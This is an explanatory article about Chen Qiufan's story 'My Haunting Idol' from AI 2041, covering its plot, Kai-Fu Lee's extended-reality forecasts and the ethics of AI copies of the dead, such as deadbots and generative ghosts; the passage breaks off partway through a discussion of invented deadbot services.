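# "My Haunting Idol": Chen Qiufan's story of an AI ghost, and manipulation through immersive media

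## The story and how it came to be written

"My Haunting Idol" is a science fiction story by the Chinese novelist Chen Qiufan, also known as Stanley Chan. In Tokyo in 2041, Aiko, a shy music fan, meets the ghost of her idol, the singer Hiroshi X, and sets out to learn how he died. The ghost is made with artificial intelligence and immersive media. The story raises the questions of what an AI copy of a dead or invented person is, and how far someone who controls what a person sees and hears can steer that person.

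The story is the fifth of ten in *AI 2041* (2021), which Chen wrote with Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, venture capitalist and former president of Google China. All ten stories take place in 2041, in settings that range from Nigeria to Iceland, and an essay by Lee on the technology follows each one. Lee's essay on this story discusses virtual, augmented and mixed reality, brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals to it), and the ethical and social issues that come with them.

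### How Lee and Chen divided the work

Lee thought that most people got their ideas about AI from science fiction, the news and famous people who knew little about the technology, and that these ideas were too gloomy. He wanted a book that would reach readers who avoid technical subjects, so he approached Chen, a former Google colleague who had become a prize-winning writer. According to Lee and Chen's introductions to *AI 2041*, Lee then drew up a "technology map", with estimates of when each technology would mature, how long developers would need to gather data for it, and how easily a company could turn it into a product. He added the regulations and other obstacles he expected, and dilemmas that might make a good story. Chen then invented the characters, settings and plots.

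Lee and Chen kept to technologies that Lee thought had a better than 80 percent chance of arriving within twenty years. Lee was pleased that they could do without teleportation or aliens. The rule matters more for this story than for the others in the book because it excludes a real ghost. Whatever Aiko meets has to be something engineers could build by 2041, and a reader who has seen Lee's introduction knows this before starting the story.

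Chen wrote the stories in Chinese, and four translators put them into English. In the 2024 paperback, "My Haunting Idol" takes up 33 pages and Lee's essay about eleven. Lee also wrote a short note before each story, which Robbins (2021), in *Exploring Humanity's Many Possible AI Futures*, compares to the host's remarks to camera in *The Twilight Zone*. The critic Wolfe (2022), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041*, describes the division of labour: "Where Lee writes about issues, Chen writes about characters." In this story, Chen added the lonely fan to the headsets and software that Lee's map could supply.

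### Idols, personas and the technology around them

The chapter's technologies are collectively called extended reality (XR), according to the review in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk*. XR covers virtual reality (VR), a fully simulated scene; augmented reality (AR), which lays images over the real scene; and mixed reality (MR), in which simulated objects interact with the real scene. Pop music already uses XR. *Hop Step Sing!* is a VR project that began in 2016, promising idols whom fans could meet in virtual space. In *Hop Step Sing! Everywhere!*, Chida, Ishimaru and Pun (2025) added a pass-through function to the project's eighth interactive music video. It shows the headset wearer the real room, so the idol seems to have come to visit.

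A virtual idol is a pop star who is a designed character, performed by software, hidden people or both. The best-known is Hatsune Miku, a girl with green twin ponytails and a school uniform. According to 新民网's *虚拟偶像爆红 但她真的完美无缺？* (2021), a feature from a Shanghai newspaper's website, a Japanese company created her in 2007 as the face and voice of a program for composing songs. Fans who were not professional musicians bought the program and typed in their own songs for her to sing. Others drew her, choreographed her and wrote novels about her. She went on to fill dozens of concerts around the world and advertise Louis Vuitton and Toyota.

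Miku sings what a user gives her but cannot hold a conversation. An AI persona is a character with a consistent voice, look and manner that an AI system generates in conversation. In *'AI 2041' warns readers about the future of AI*, Hueter (2026) compares the story with Character.AI, a service that appeared a year after the book and lets people text celebrities and fictional characters as if they were real. Hiroshi's ghost combines the fame of a virtual idol with an AI persona's ability to converse.

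Aiko's attachment to Hiroshi is a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond in which a fan feels close to a public figure or character who does not know them. That figure or character does not have to be a living person. Uncanny Magazine's *Crawling Out of the Laptop* describes a man who "married" Hatsune Miku, the character in his Gatebox, a device that displays an animated companion at home. He said he had been dating her for ten years. The wedding cost two million yen and had thirty-nine guests. The article traces the genre back to a 1987 Famicom game in which players courted a character modelled on Miho Nakayama, a real idol of the time. So Japanese fans had simulated romances with copies of living stars, and later with characters who had never lived, well before Chen imagined Hiroshi X.

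### What happens to Aiko

Reviewers agree that the story involves a fan, a dead idol, a ghost and a death to explain, but they give few other details and sometimes contradict one another. The most detailed outline is in tianpan.co's *AI 2041*, a long blog post that summarises the whole book and is the only source for several plot points. Its summary of the book's opening story matches the excerpt that accompanies Spry's *New sci-fi anthology 'AI 2041' presents hopeful realities of artificial intelligence*, including the detail of the masks that a boy shows his classmates. The post is less careful elsewhere. For example, it credits Lee with the remark that XR is "like dreaming with your eyes open", which 3M Health Information Systems attributes to Dr Brennan Spiegel.

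In tianpan.co's outline, the story begins with a séance at which Aiko and her friends try to reach the spirit of Hiroshi X, who has died in mysterious circumstances. Through the medium, Hiroshi's voice begs for help and insists that his death was not what it seemed. Aiko takes the plea seriously enough to act on it, though it is unclear from the outline how firmly she believes in spirits. Hernandez writes in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* that the ghost is not really Hiroshi's, because Hiroshi was "never really a person" but a virtual character on a server. Neither account explains how his voice came to speak through a medium.

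Aiko is a receptive listener. Hiroshi's music has consoled her all her life, according to tianpan.co. She feels overlooked and struggles with her mental health, and she projects those troubles onto him. She believes their bond goes beyond ordinary fandom. Until the séance, it is a parasocial relationship like any other, and if Hernandez is right, there was never a man who could have returned her feelings.

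Hiroshi then appears to her in a series of virtual settings. She experiences these as meetings with the singer she loved and questions him about his death, but he is an AI reconstruction shown to her through XR equipment. The accounts differ on who starts these meetings. In those by Hernandez and tianpan.co, Aiko summons the ghost, and in Hueter's she brings Hiroshi back to life. In a reader's summary on BookWyrm's *AI 2041* page, the ghost appears to a fan who wants to solve the mystery. The Computer History Museum's *AI 2041* event page describes the fan as "swept up" in an immersive form of celebrity worship. This leaves open whether she chose any of it, whereas the Aiko who summons the ghost chooses at least to do that.

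The middle of the story is a detective plot. Aiko investigates Hiroshi's dealings with his manager, members of his crew and the wider entertainment business. She learns that he was under crushing pressure from the industry and from fans like herself. She believes she is uncovering the secrets of a real person's life. If Hiroshi was only ever a character, somebody must have written that life story or set up a system that could write it.

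The clues lead Aiko to discover that Hiroshi was poisoned, although the official report was that he drowned. This is true only within Hiroshi's life story, outside which there was no body of water and no corpse. Of these accounts, only tianpan.co gives the method, although Hernandez and the review on Apple Books also call the death a murder, and in the latter Aiko solves it. None of them names the killer. According to tianpan.co, Aiko learns when she confronts the ghost that Hiroshi's own longing for connection and acceptance led to his end. That could mean that he trusted the wrong person or that he had a hand in his own death.

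In the last scene that tianpan.co describes, a technology company offers Aiko the chance to work with it on stories for virtual spaces. The post mentions her "decision" and her change from passive fan to active creator, so she presumably accepts. If so, she ends the story with more control over her life than she had at the séance. Hueter's version is harsher in tone, with businesses making money from Hiroshi's virtual self after his death. The two versions are compatible, since a company that profits from Hiroshi would have good reason to hire the fan who knows him best. The offer could be a reward or the last step in a long sales pitch, depending on who had been running the ghost.

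### Was Hiroshi X ever human?

Hiroshi was probably never a living person. The main evidence is Hernandez, who states this without qualification and treats it as the story's twist. Apple Books calls Hiroshi "computer-generated" and tianpan.co calls him a virtual idol. Both descriptions support this reading, but only Hernandez rules out a human performer who died, since some virtual idols have a hidden performer behind the animated figure.

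Hueter, the BookWyrm reader and the Computer History Museum all write of a dead idol or an idol brought back to life, but none of them says that he was once human. They describe the situation much as Aiko would have at the start, which is how people summarize a story when they don't want to spoil its ending.

Lee's account is harder to set aside because he is one of the book's two authors. In his foreword to the 2024 paperback, he mentions people who use generative AI to "reincarnate" dead relatives as so-called griefbots, and adds that he explored the topic "with celebrities" in "My Haunting Idol". Read alone, that remark suggests a dead human star. But Lee makes it in passing, in a foreword from mid-2023 that links one chapter after another to the news, and he does not say there that Hiroshi was ever alive. The remark shows what Lee thought the story was useful for, whereas Hernandez was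 describing what happens in it.

So Aiko mourns someone who never existed, and the ghost is a new performance of a fictional character. This changes whose permission a company would need to make such a ghost, because there is no dead man whose wishes it could follow or whose family it could ask.

The accounts also leave out two equally important facts about the plot, who built the ghost and whether Aiko agreed to take part. The company that makes the offer at the end is the obvious suspect, since it evidently has the skill and the motive, but neither tianpan.co nor any of the reviewers connects it with the séance. Aiko summons the ghost, but a person can do that at a party without agreeing to become the central player in somebody's production, let alone to let its makers study her grief and respond to it.

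### What Chen had seen of virtual reality and of fans

Chen had worked in marketing in the industry he was writing about. Wired (2021) reports that he returned to the internet company Baidu in 2013 to work on product marketing and strategy, and two years later joined the marketing team of a virtual-reality startup in Beijing. He liked the idealism of technology companies, which believed that one well-made product could change billions of lives, but he came to feel that their ideals were "ultimately hollow at the core". In 2017 he left the startup to write full-time.

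Chen had also helped to create W1Bo-805, an android version of the singer and actor Wang Yibo, for the April 2020 cover story of the fashion magazine *GQ*. According to RADII's *Author Stanley Chen on Collaborating with AI*, Wang's fans liked the android, its blue hair and its environmental message. W1Bo-805 differs from Hiroshi X in that its original was alive and famous.

Fans of another star, Xiao Zhan, were less friendly. Xiao had acted opposite Wang in the hit series *The Untamed*, and some of his fans had reported Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction site, for hosting homoerotic pictures of him. China then blocked the site. Its users turned on Xiao in revenge, and he apparently lost several lucrative advertising campaigns. Chen had defended the archive in a post and criticised the fans who targeted it. When the *GQ* cover drew attention to Chen, Xiao's fans found the post and attacked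 him over it. In an interview with RADII, Chen called the attacks nonsense, but he also said, "These fan groups are so big that it is kind of dangerous."

By the time of that interview, Chen was already planning a collection of stories about humans and artificial intelligence, so the quarrel and the book belong to the same period. He does not link Xiao's followers to the fans whose demands weigh on Hiroshi X, either in the RADII interview or in his introduction to *AI 2041*, and he does not say that the android or the VR job gave him the idea for the story. Those experiences show only that he had first-hand knowledge of what he was writing about.

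For an earlier story, "State of Trance", Chen fed his writing to a program that then generated paragraphs in a version of his style. Lee had introduced him to the technology. The output was often nonsense, so Chen invented characters who speak like machines trying to pass for human, so that the odd sentences would fit the story. "State of Trance" won a literary prize with an AI judge, 0.001 percent ahead of a story by the Nobel laureate Mo Yan.

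Chen says in his introduction that he and Lee wanted to portray a future they would like to live in, and he told Spry that he had seen enough dystopias. Hueter nevertheless found "My Haunting Idol" the most terrifying story in the collection, while the Apple Books reviewer loved it as a mystery. Hernandez thought other writers could have made outright dystopias from the same material. When Spry asked Chen which of the ten stories best expressed his hopes for AI, he chose the last, "Dreaming of Plenitude", about a society that has ended hunger and poverty.

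## Kai-Fu Lee's commentary and how its forecasts stand

Lee's essay on the story begins with the purpose of XR. He argues that a good immersive experience gives people the sensations they would have in a real place, until they cannot tell what is real from what a computer has made. He calls the result "presence", the feeling of being in a simulated place or with a simulated person. Porsche's engineering magazine drew the article *XR* (2023) from *AI 2041* and printed it under Lee and Chen's names. In it, Lee describes the devices that could fool each of the senses, then considers how people would control them and why the scenes are so hard to make.

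Lee expected XR to transform entertainment, training, retail, healthcare, sport and travel within twenty years, probably beginning with entertainment. He did not count on scientific breakthroughs. In his introduction to Lee and Chen's book, he explains that he mostly extrapolated from existing technologies, and admits that he may have overestimated or underestimated some of them. Five of the twenty years have now passed, which is long enough to see which technologies are developing as fast as he forecast.

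### Glasses before contact lenses

Lee starts with sight because it is the most acute sense. Shortly before the book came out, he complained to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, that headsets were big, heavy and nerdy-looking and could make people dizzy. In that interview, *2041 envisioned*, he predicted glasses no thicker or heavier than normal frames, and he thought AR glasses should arrive within ten years, so by about 2031.

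Companies already sell something close to that. The MemoMind One, a pair of glasses with two small displays, went on sale with ZEISS prescription lenses on 30 November 2026. Its first markets are China and the US, where the price starts at $779, according to GeekRadar's *MemoMind One puts a ZEISS prescription in the same frame* (2026). In October, Pero's *Eye Tracking Could Be the Next Big Smart Glasses Trend* (2026) described the Rokid Color, a new 55-gram Chinese model with a colour screen for notifications, videos and framing photographs. Meta has so far released one model with a display.

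These glasses come closer to Lee's forecast in size than in what the wearer sees, which is a screen for messages and videos rather than a lifelike singer in the room. GESDA's *Extended Reality*, a survey by a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, describes simple smart glasses as popular with consumers. The more capable glasses that Meta and Google have demonstrated remain research prototypes, and companies have struggled to find a use popular enough to justify the investment. The *Hop Step Sing!* video in which an idol visits the viewer's room runs on a headset.

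Lee expected more of contact lenses. "Beyond XR glasses," he writes in the Porsche article, they "may be the first XR technology" to gain mass acceptance. He may mean that lenses will reach the mass market before glasses do, or that they will be the next success after glasses. If he meant the first, the forecast now looks unlikely to come true, since several kinds of display glasses are already on sale and the companies developing display lenses have yet to sell one.

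Lee backed contact lenses because other people cannot see them. Several start-ups had prototypes that held displays and sensors inside the lens and relied on an outside processor, such as a phone. He thought the lenses' invisibility would win over buyers by 2041, and that the industry would have overcome problems of cost, privacy and regulation by then.

One of the start-ups, Mojo Vision, soon tested its lens in a human eye. Its chief executive, Drew Perkins, wore it on 23 June 2022 and said it worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mojo Vision Puts Its AR Contact Lens Into Its CEO’s Eyes (Literally)*. Just over six months later, he announced that he could not raise the money to continue work on the lens. Perkins (2023), in *A New Direction for Mojo Vision’s Groundbreaking Technology*, blamed the slumping economy, tight capital markets and the unproven demand for advanced AR products. The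 company turned to selling the tiny displays it had developed for the lens and laid off three quarters of its staff, according to Axios' *Smart contact lens startup pivoting, laying off 75% of staff* (2023).

XPANCEO, a Dubai company founded in 2021, has had more success with investors. It raised $250 million in mid-2025 and employs about 100 people, according to the technology site The Gadgeteer. In March 2026, XPANCEO (2026) announced that it had built more than 28 prototypes to test separate functions. It expected to finish its first lens combining a display, health sensors and wireless power by the end of the year, and its two founders plan to wear that lens in public early in 2027. The company told CNN that a version could be on sale "as soon as 2030", The Gadgeteer reports.

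That would leave eleven years for the price to fall before Lee's deadline. But XPANCEO's lens needs a visible companion device. Pixel Magazine's *Lentes de contacto “inteligentes” prometem chegar aos olhos em 2030* (2026) describes a device at the side of the head, with a camera, earpiece and microphone, that supplies the power and does most of the computing. If people have to wear hardware on their heads, the lens loses much of the advantage Lee based his forecast on. XPANCEO hopes eventually to power the lens from body heat or sunlight, though The Gadgeteer thinks this is probably several years off.

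### Sound, touch and control

Lee predicted that by 2030 good earphones would be almost invisible and perhaps comfortable enough to wear all day. Some manufacturers have since added cameras to open-ear earphones, which Pero (2026) describes as a new category in *An Unholy Union of Smart Glasses and Wireless Earbuds Is Upon Us*. The open design suits all-day wear because the wearer can still hear the street, but the camera gives other people a reason to notice the earphones.

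Lee combines the earphones and lenses in what the book calls a smartstream, its successor to the smartphone. The display covers the wearer's field of view, and the wearer operates it by voice, gesture or typing in the air. The device could give the wearer an acquaintance's name, translate abroad, guide them out of a natural disaster, or alert them that a nearby shop has something they want to buy. Lee treats the shopping alert as one more convenience and does not ask who pays for it.

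Touch is further behind. Lee describes gloves that let people pick up virtual objects and feel them, and suits that let them feel heat, cold, a punch or a caress. An embrace would presumably mean more to a fan like Aiko than a sharper picture. GESDA reports that researchers have built gloves, vests and bracelets that simulate pressure, texture and temperature using vibration, electrical stimulation or materials that change shape. Because these can be cumbersome, some researchers aim ultrasound at bare skin instead. GESDA expects the technology to take another ten years of research to mature, which would still be in time for 2041.

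Lee's forecast about how people will control XR devices is already coming true. When he wrote the essay, users held a controller in one hand, which he thought felt unnatural when the rest of the experience was lifelike. He wanted eye tracking, movement tracking, gesture recognition and speech understanding to replace it. Many devices now let users point with their gaze or make simple hand movements, and the Rokid Color tracks its wearer's eyes. *Prism puts an eye-controlled Linux computer on your face* (White, 2026) describes the Prism 1, which needs no phone because the computer is in the glasses. Its maker is targeting developers and businesses first. Any device that responds to a glance has to record where its wearer looks, so eye control adds to the data problem that worries Lee.

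### Brain-computer interfaces

With a brain-computer interface, a user would not even need to glance. In the Porsche article, Lee expects XR to collect data from "our eyes, ears, limbs, and eventually our brains", but he doesn't say when it will reach our brains. The reviewer for 3M Health Information Systems writes that in twenty years people will need sight, speech and brain-computer interfaces to interact with mixed reality. This is the reviewer's summary, and it may be more definite than anything Lee wrote.

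In 2024 Elon Musk's company Neuralink put an implant in the brain of Noland Arbaugh, a 29-year-old man with quadriplegia. Part of it malfunctioned within months, according to GZERO Media's *How neurotech could enhance our brains using AI*. The implant reads signals from Arbaugh's brain so that he can operate a computer by thought, but it does not send him pictures or sounds. A similar device would give Aiko a new way to control the scene, but it would have to send signals into her brain to make her see or feel Hiroshi.

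GESDA expects both uses in about 25 years, around 2050. By then, it expects people to control XR mainly by thought, and implants or other devices to produce sensations identical to real ones. If Lee meant that healthy people would be using brain-computer interfaces for entertainment by 2041, then of his forecasts, this one fits his 80 percent rule least well.

### Building the scene

Lee names content creation as a major obstacle. A film director decides what the audience sees, while the maker of an XR scene has to prepare for every choice the user might make, model the physics of real and virtual objects, simulate light and weather, and make it all look real. Lee considers this much harder than making a video game or an app. Chen's plot adds another difficulty because the ghost has to answer Aiko's questions.

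AI has made much of this work easier. GESDA reports that software can now turn images from a moving camera into a detailed 3D model and show a photorealistic scene from any point of view. It can also label the objects in a room and make a virtual object collide with the furniture or disappear behind it. Large technology and gaming companies give developers many of these tools for free. Large language models can control a simulated body and hold a conversation, so a writer no longer has to script every reply.

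Physics and spatial reasoning remain harder. GESDA sees promise in "world models", AI systems that learn the spatial and physical properties of an environment and predict how it will change. Such a system could generate parts of a scene as the user explores it, so its maker would not have to prepare every possibility in advance. GESDA still thinks XR content needs to become much easier to create.

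Lee himself noticed the change. In his foreword to the 2024 paperback of his and Chen's book, he calls the relative cost of creation "negligible" and gives the example of an advertising campaign that would once have taken ten people a week and could now take one person with AI an hour. He was writing about words, pictures and websites, which are simpler than XR scenes. Even so, the obstacle he stressed in 2021 has shrunk faster than the hardware has improved. In 2026 a developer would find it easier to make a ghost that converses than the contact lenses through which Aiko might see it.

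### Devices that record everything

Lee's main worry follows from his forecast that people will wear these devices all day. The devices would capture the world around them and build up what he calls an "infinite memory repository". He sees the appeal, since a business could search for the video of a customer making a promise they later broke. But he doubts that people want someone to store every word they say, and he asks what would happen if the data fell into the wrong hands, or if a trusted application used it with an "unknown externality".

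An externality is a side effect that a product's designers didn't account for. In the book's first story, for example, a family in Mumbai joins an insurance scheme whose AI nudges customers towards better lives, and the nudges get in the way of the teenage daughter's search for love. The AI is pursuing the goal the insurer gave it, using data the family agreed to share.

Devices are starting to record more intimate things than the broken promise in Lee's example. Pero (2026) reports in *Smart Glasses Want to Be the Next Gadget* that makers of smart glasses are moving into health tracking, including tracking eyes, monitoring temperature and detecting tiny facial movements. XPANCEO wants its lenses to measure glucose and stress hormones in tears. Pixel Magazine points out that this is far more intrusive than counting steps.

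Lee was more confident in an essay for *Time* published when the book came out. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, Lee (2021) wrote that devices would learn people's motives from every action, movement and utterance, but "in a secure way that protects our privacy". He does not explain in the essay how engineers would achieve this. The contents list of Lee and Chen's book places the technical remedies with the ninth story. They include federated learning, which trains an AI model while the data stays on people's own devices. That might stop a thief from copying Aiko's data, but it would not stop the company behind the ghost from using what the model had learned about her.

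In the Porsche article, Lee does not consider a company that uses the recordings as it planned, to work out what moves a person and then show it to them. GESDA does ask how to prevent deception or manipulation when AI agents can alter what a user perceives. It also asks whether users will control their own agents or companies will provide them as a service.

Lee's essay also does not discuss fans, grief or copies of the dead. The contents list includes none of these subjects under the essay, and it places deepfakes, AI forgeries of a real person's face or voice, with the second story. Lee's remark about griefbots is in the 2024 foreword, and he does not say whether he approves of them. His next sentence is about a meeting in Rome where Pope Francis, a rabbi and an Islamic scholar discussed AI and its theological consequences.

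The ITU interviewer also asked Lee whether people might come to prefer bots to their spouses or friends. Lee thought it might happen in his lifetime, though not to him, because a bot only matches patterns and has no emotions. "Remind yourself: AI will not love you back!" he said. That reminder would not help Aiko much, because she had loved Hiroshi for years even though he did not love her back.

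### Is the book too optimistic?

Hernandez accuses Lee and Chen of "AI boosterism", meaning that they promote the technology more than they question it. In his view, they treat bleak outcomes as exceptions, such as a new caste system that could arise only in countries that fall behind. He also points to "The Job Savior", the eighth story, in which a universal basic income leads to depression and drug addiction and the government soon withdraws it. People without work are then given fake jobs in a virtual world. Hernandez finds this chilling and at odds with the book's rosy outlook.

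Lee and Chen set out to write a hopeful book, though "without disregarding AI's faults or nuances", as Chen put it. Lee believes that too much pessimism could help bring about the outcomes people fear, according to *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), an account of his October 2021 talk at the Computer History Museum. He also has money at stake. He told the audience that replacing people is the main selling point of 80 percent of the AI companies his firm invests in.

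In the same talk, Lee warned that it was probably too late for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, and he feared "huge wealth inequality" as AI took over routine jobs. He thought workers who retrained and then lost their new jobs too might fall into depression or addiction, or retreat into virtual reality. He described one possible future in which virtual reality is so compelling that people want to meet less, but he hoped for another in which they value company more. He told the story of a care robot in a home for the elderly, where residents used its customer-service function most because they wanted somebody to talk to.

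A simple booster would hardly volunteer all this, so Hernandez's charge is too broad as a description of Lee. It fits the Porsche article better. There Lee asks whether people really want someone to store their every word, leaves the question open, and then says we should "orient ourselves to this inevitability". Yet he ends his introduction to the book by insisting that people are masters of their fate and that no technological revolution will change that. If he is right, people could refuse to wear a device that records everything, or insist on rules for what its maker may do with the recordings.

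## What an AI copy of a dead star is, and who may permit it

A dead person cannot refuse to appear in a recording or set rules for recordings that other people hold. Fans, broadcasters and technology companies have already recreated dead performers, using methods that audiences may be unable to tell apart. Someone in a headset who sees what looks like a dead singer could be watching a performance the singer made for that purpose, software that imitates him, or a character who never had a body. The singer agreed to the first but may not have been asked about the second, and in the third case there was no performer to ask.

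### A recording, a copy and a character

The Japanese composer Ryuichi Sakamoto spent the last four years of his life helping to make *Kagami*, a mixed-reality concert, with the New York studio Tin Drum. Cameras captured him in three dimensions as he played the piano, and he knew what they were for. Audience members share a room, wear transparent headsets and can walk up to his image to watch his hands. Sakamoto died in 2023, and an expanded version ran in Osaka from June to October 2026, according to The VR Collective's *KAGAMI+ Brings Ryuichi Sakamoto Back to the Stage in Mixed Reality*. His image plays only what he played for the cameras, and the audience can't ask it questions.

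Hibari Misora, one of Japan's most popular singers, died in 1989 and never had the chance to agree to an AI copy of her voice. In 2019 the broadcaster NHK and Yamaha trained software on her recordings so that a synthetic version of her voice could sing a new song on television. People also wrote a spoken message for the synthetic voice to deliver between verses, telling listeners that she had been watching over them. Her son supported the project, while the musician Tatsuro Yamashita called it blasphemy.

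In March 2024, AI-generated videos of several dead celebrities spread on Chinese short-video platforms, including one in which the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang greeted his fans. His father said that nobody had consulted the family and that he wanted the video removed. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) traces the case through Chinese press reports, one of which linked such videos to a commercial market that included paid courses in making them. Later reports included claims that the videos had been removed, but Shi and DiFranzo could not confirm this across the platforms.

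Hatsune Miku, by contrast, was never alive. Akihiko Kondo "married" the version of her in his Gatebox device. According to Uncanny Magazine, he credits her with pulling him out of a severe depression that followed bullying at work. In 2020 the device's maker ended the Miku service, so he could no longer talk at home to the version he had married, though Miku's songs and concerts continued.

Hiroshi X belongs with Miku, since he was probably never a living man. To Aiko, though, he looks like Misora or Qiao, because she believes that a man died. A hidden performer, known in Japanese as the "person inside", may also have played him. Wu (2024) explains in *Virtual idols* that a company can replace this performer without changing the character, or announce that the idol has "graduated", meaning that all activity stops and the account closes. A fatal drowning would be an unusual way to announce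 a graduation. If the ghost used the performer's voice, the company might have needed a living person's permission after all.

### Generative ghosts

A deadbot is an AI persona built from the traces a dead person left, such as messages, recordings and images. Some deadbots can only repeat those traces. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of his father, Fred, that answers questions with exact quotations from Fred's letters and other papers. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) gives that name to AI agents that can also produce new material in character. Such a ghost could comment on an election held after the person's death. It might also act on the person's behalf, for instance by earning money for the family.

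Morris and Brubaker classify these ghosts by the choices their makers face. One is provenance, meaning who created or authorised the ghost. People can make a "first-party" ghost of themselves before they die, while relatives, employers or strangers can make a "third-party" one, with or without permission. The ghost can speak as the dead person, which Morris and Brubaker call reincarnation, or about them, which they call representation. It can stay as the person was at death or keep developing, so that a dead child might appear to grow up. A maker may also create several ghosts for different audiences instead of one, and may give a ghost a robot body or an avatar in mixed reality.

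Hiroshi's ghost speaks as Hiroshi and has a visible body. Morris and Brubaker think both features could make a mourner more likely to believe that the ghost is the dead person. They also suspect that reincarnating historical and public figures carries less risk than reincarnating friends and family. That is plausible for Abraham Lincoln but not for Hiroshi, because Aiko feels closer to him than to almost anyone she knows.

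One risk they list is a "second death", in which the ghost disappears and the mourner grieves again. This could happen if the company fails, the family stops paying, or the software no longer runs on new machines. Kondo suffered a similar loss, although no one had died.

### The argument against copying the dead without consent

The objection to a ghost like Qiao's can be set out as three premises:

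1. People have interests, such as privacy and reputation, that survive their deaths.
2. A generated persona puts new words in a dead person's mouth.
3. Only that person could have authorised those words.

If all three are true, an unauthorised ghost wrongs the person it imitates, however kind its maker's intentions.

The idea that a person's interests survive death has support in law and philosophy. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) draws on the legal scholar Edina Harbinja's notion of "postmortem privacy", a right to control what becomes of one's reputation, secrets and memory after death. It also cites the philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi, who compare a dead person's data to a corpse and argue that nobody should use it solely for profit. Most people think it wrong to break a deathbed promise, even though the dead person can't find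 out or feel insulted.

It is harder to say what these interests forbid. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska rely on human dignity, but they acknowledge that critics find the concept too vague to be useful in practice. An interest in one's reputation can hardly include protection from every joke, since living people have no such protection. Nor does it always outweigh the comfort that a copy gives mourners, so someone still has to weigh the claims of the dead against those of the living.

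The premise about new words applies to Misora's message to her listeners, but not to *Kagami* or Kurzweil's chatbot. Satire is a harder case. In January 2024 an unauthorised comedy special called *I'm Glad I'm Dead* used AI to imitate the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008. Nobody who saw the title could think that Carlin had written it, and impressionists have always made up words for the people they imitate. But an impressionist's face shows the audience who is speaking, whereas a clip in Carlin's voice can circulate without the title. Even with its title, the special distressed Carlin's daughter.

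A label helps only in part. Shi and DiFranzo point out that it can identify a video as software-generated without showing whether the words were recorded or invented. Invented words can also affect what survivors remember. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) describe a woman who showed an old photograph to a deadbot of her grandmother. The deadbot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the software had made it up.

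The weakest of the three claims is that only the dead could have given permission. Families decide how to bury people and whether to publish their letters, often without instructions, and sometimes they speak for them too. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports on a Harvard panel that included Stacey Wales, whose family had created an AI version of her late brother to give a victim's statement in court. Wales probably knew better than any stranger what he would have said, but the statement was still hers. Relatives can also disagree with one another or stand to make money.

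Even consent given in life leaves questions open. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him. He welcomed the project, but his wife was unsure whether she would use it. His consent also could not settle what should happen if the company later changed the model. Shi and DiFranzo therefore argue that authority over a copy is divided among the person, relatives, companies and audiences, and changes as the copy spreads. They would let affected people seek review, correction or removal, but would not give everyone an equal veto.

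There is still a strong, though narrower, argument against a stranger who publishes a first-person copy of a dead singer, especially for money. The stranger has neither the singer's permission nor a relative's knowledge and responsibilities. The case against Joshua Barbeau is much weaker. He used a service called Project December to simulate his dead fiancée, Jessica Pereira, from her messages. There is no public record that she had agreed to this, but he made the copy for himself and knew her well enough to notice when it was wrong.

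### What users get from deadbots

Barbeau's case depends partly on the comfort such a copy gives, which researchers have begun to study. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 bereaved people chatted with two versions of someone they had lost, one that spoke as the dead person and one that spoke about them. A researcher generated each reply with GPT-4, checked it and pasted it into a chat window, which usually took 60 to 90 seconds. Participants spent about 20 minutes with each version.

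Most participants found the first-person version closer and more believable, and one said it gave her closure she had badly needed. Several feared that they or a more vulnerable relative might come to depend on it. Changing the pronoun is a weak safeguard, because participants often addressed the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa" even though it was meant to keep some distance.

Participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was accurate. One man stopped believing in a copy of his stepfather after it used one greeting his stepfather never would have, even though the biographical details were correct. This matters to Aiko's investigation because she questions the ghost about Hiroshi's death, and she might believe a false answer if the ghost had his manner.

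Li and Lan interviewed 26 people in China who had used deadbots for at least a month. Users left out unpleasant facts, corrected replies that sounded wrong and gradually built an idealised version of the dead person. One woman felt that her AI grandmother had forgiven her for once thinking that death might end the real grandmother's suffering. This made her feel better, even though she knew it was not real. Another compared the deadbot to a crutch. Only one interviewee, a girl of 17, had used a bot of a celebrity she admired, so the study cannot show how fans differ from families.

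Its participants came from online platforms where people discuss digital mourning, so the sample probably favoured those who liked the technology. People on Character.AI are more divided. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), one user compares bots of the dead to the old custom of talking at graves, while another is disgusted that somebody made a bot of a dead child. Morris and Brubaker observe an important difference between the bots and the custom, which is that bots answer, whereas mourners at a grave usually have to imagine what the dead would say. *Memory and Mimesis in Our Relationships with Posthumous Avatars* goes further and argues that avatars are poorly suited to continuing a bond with the dead, especially once companies sell them.

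These studies show that deadbots can comfort people for an evening and that some people keep using them for months or years. They do not show whether deadbots help or hinder users' recovery from grief.

### Three imagined services and their safeguards

Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska use invented products to show how a deadbot could go wrong even when someone makes it out of love. In the first scenario, Bianca uses an app called MaNana to recreate her grandmother, Laura, from old messages. When the premium trial ends, advertisements start to appear in the deadbot's messages. As Bianca cooks Laura's carbonara, the deadbot recommends ordering one from a delivery service. Bianca feels she has disrespected Laura, but the app lets her delete only her own account, not the deadbot.

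Another product, Paren't, is for bereaved children. A dying mother helps train a copy of herself for her eight-year-old son. When he speaks of her in the past tense, it corrects him, and later it begins to describe meeting him in person. A third, Stay, lets a dying man, Henry, secretly prepare a deadbot for his adult children. His son ignores it and receives a barrage of reminders. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting and asks the company to turn it off. The company refuses because Henry prepaid for twenty years.

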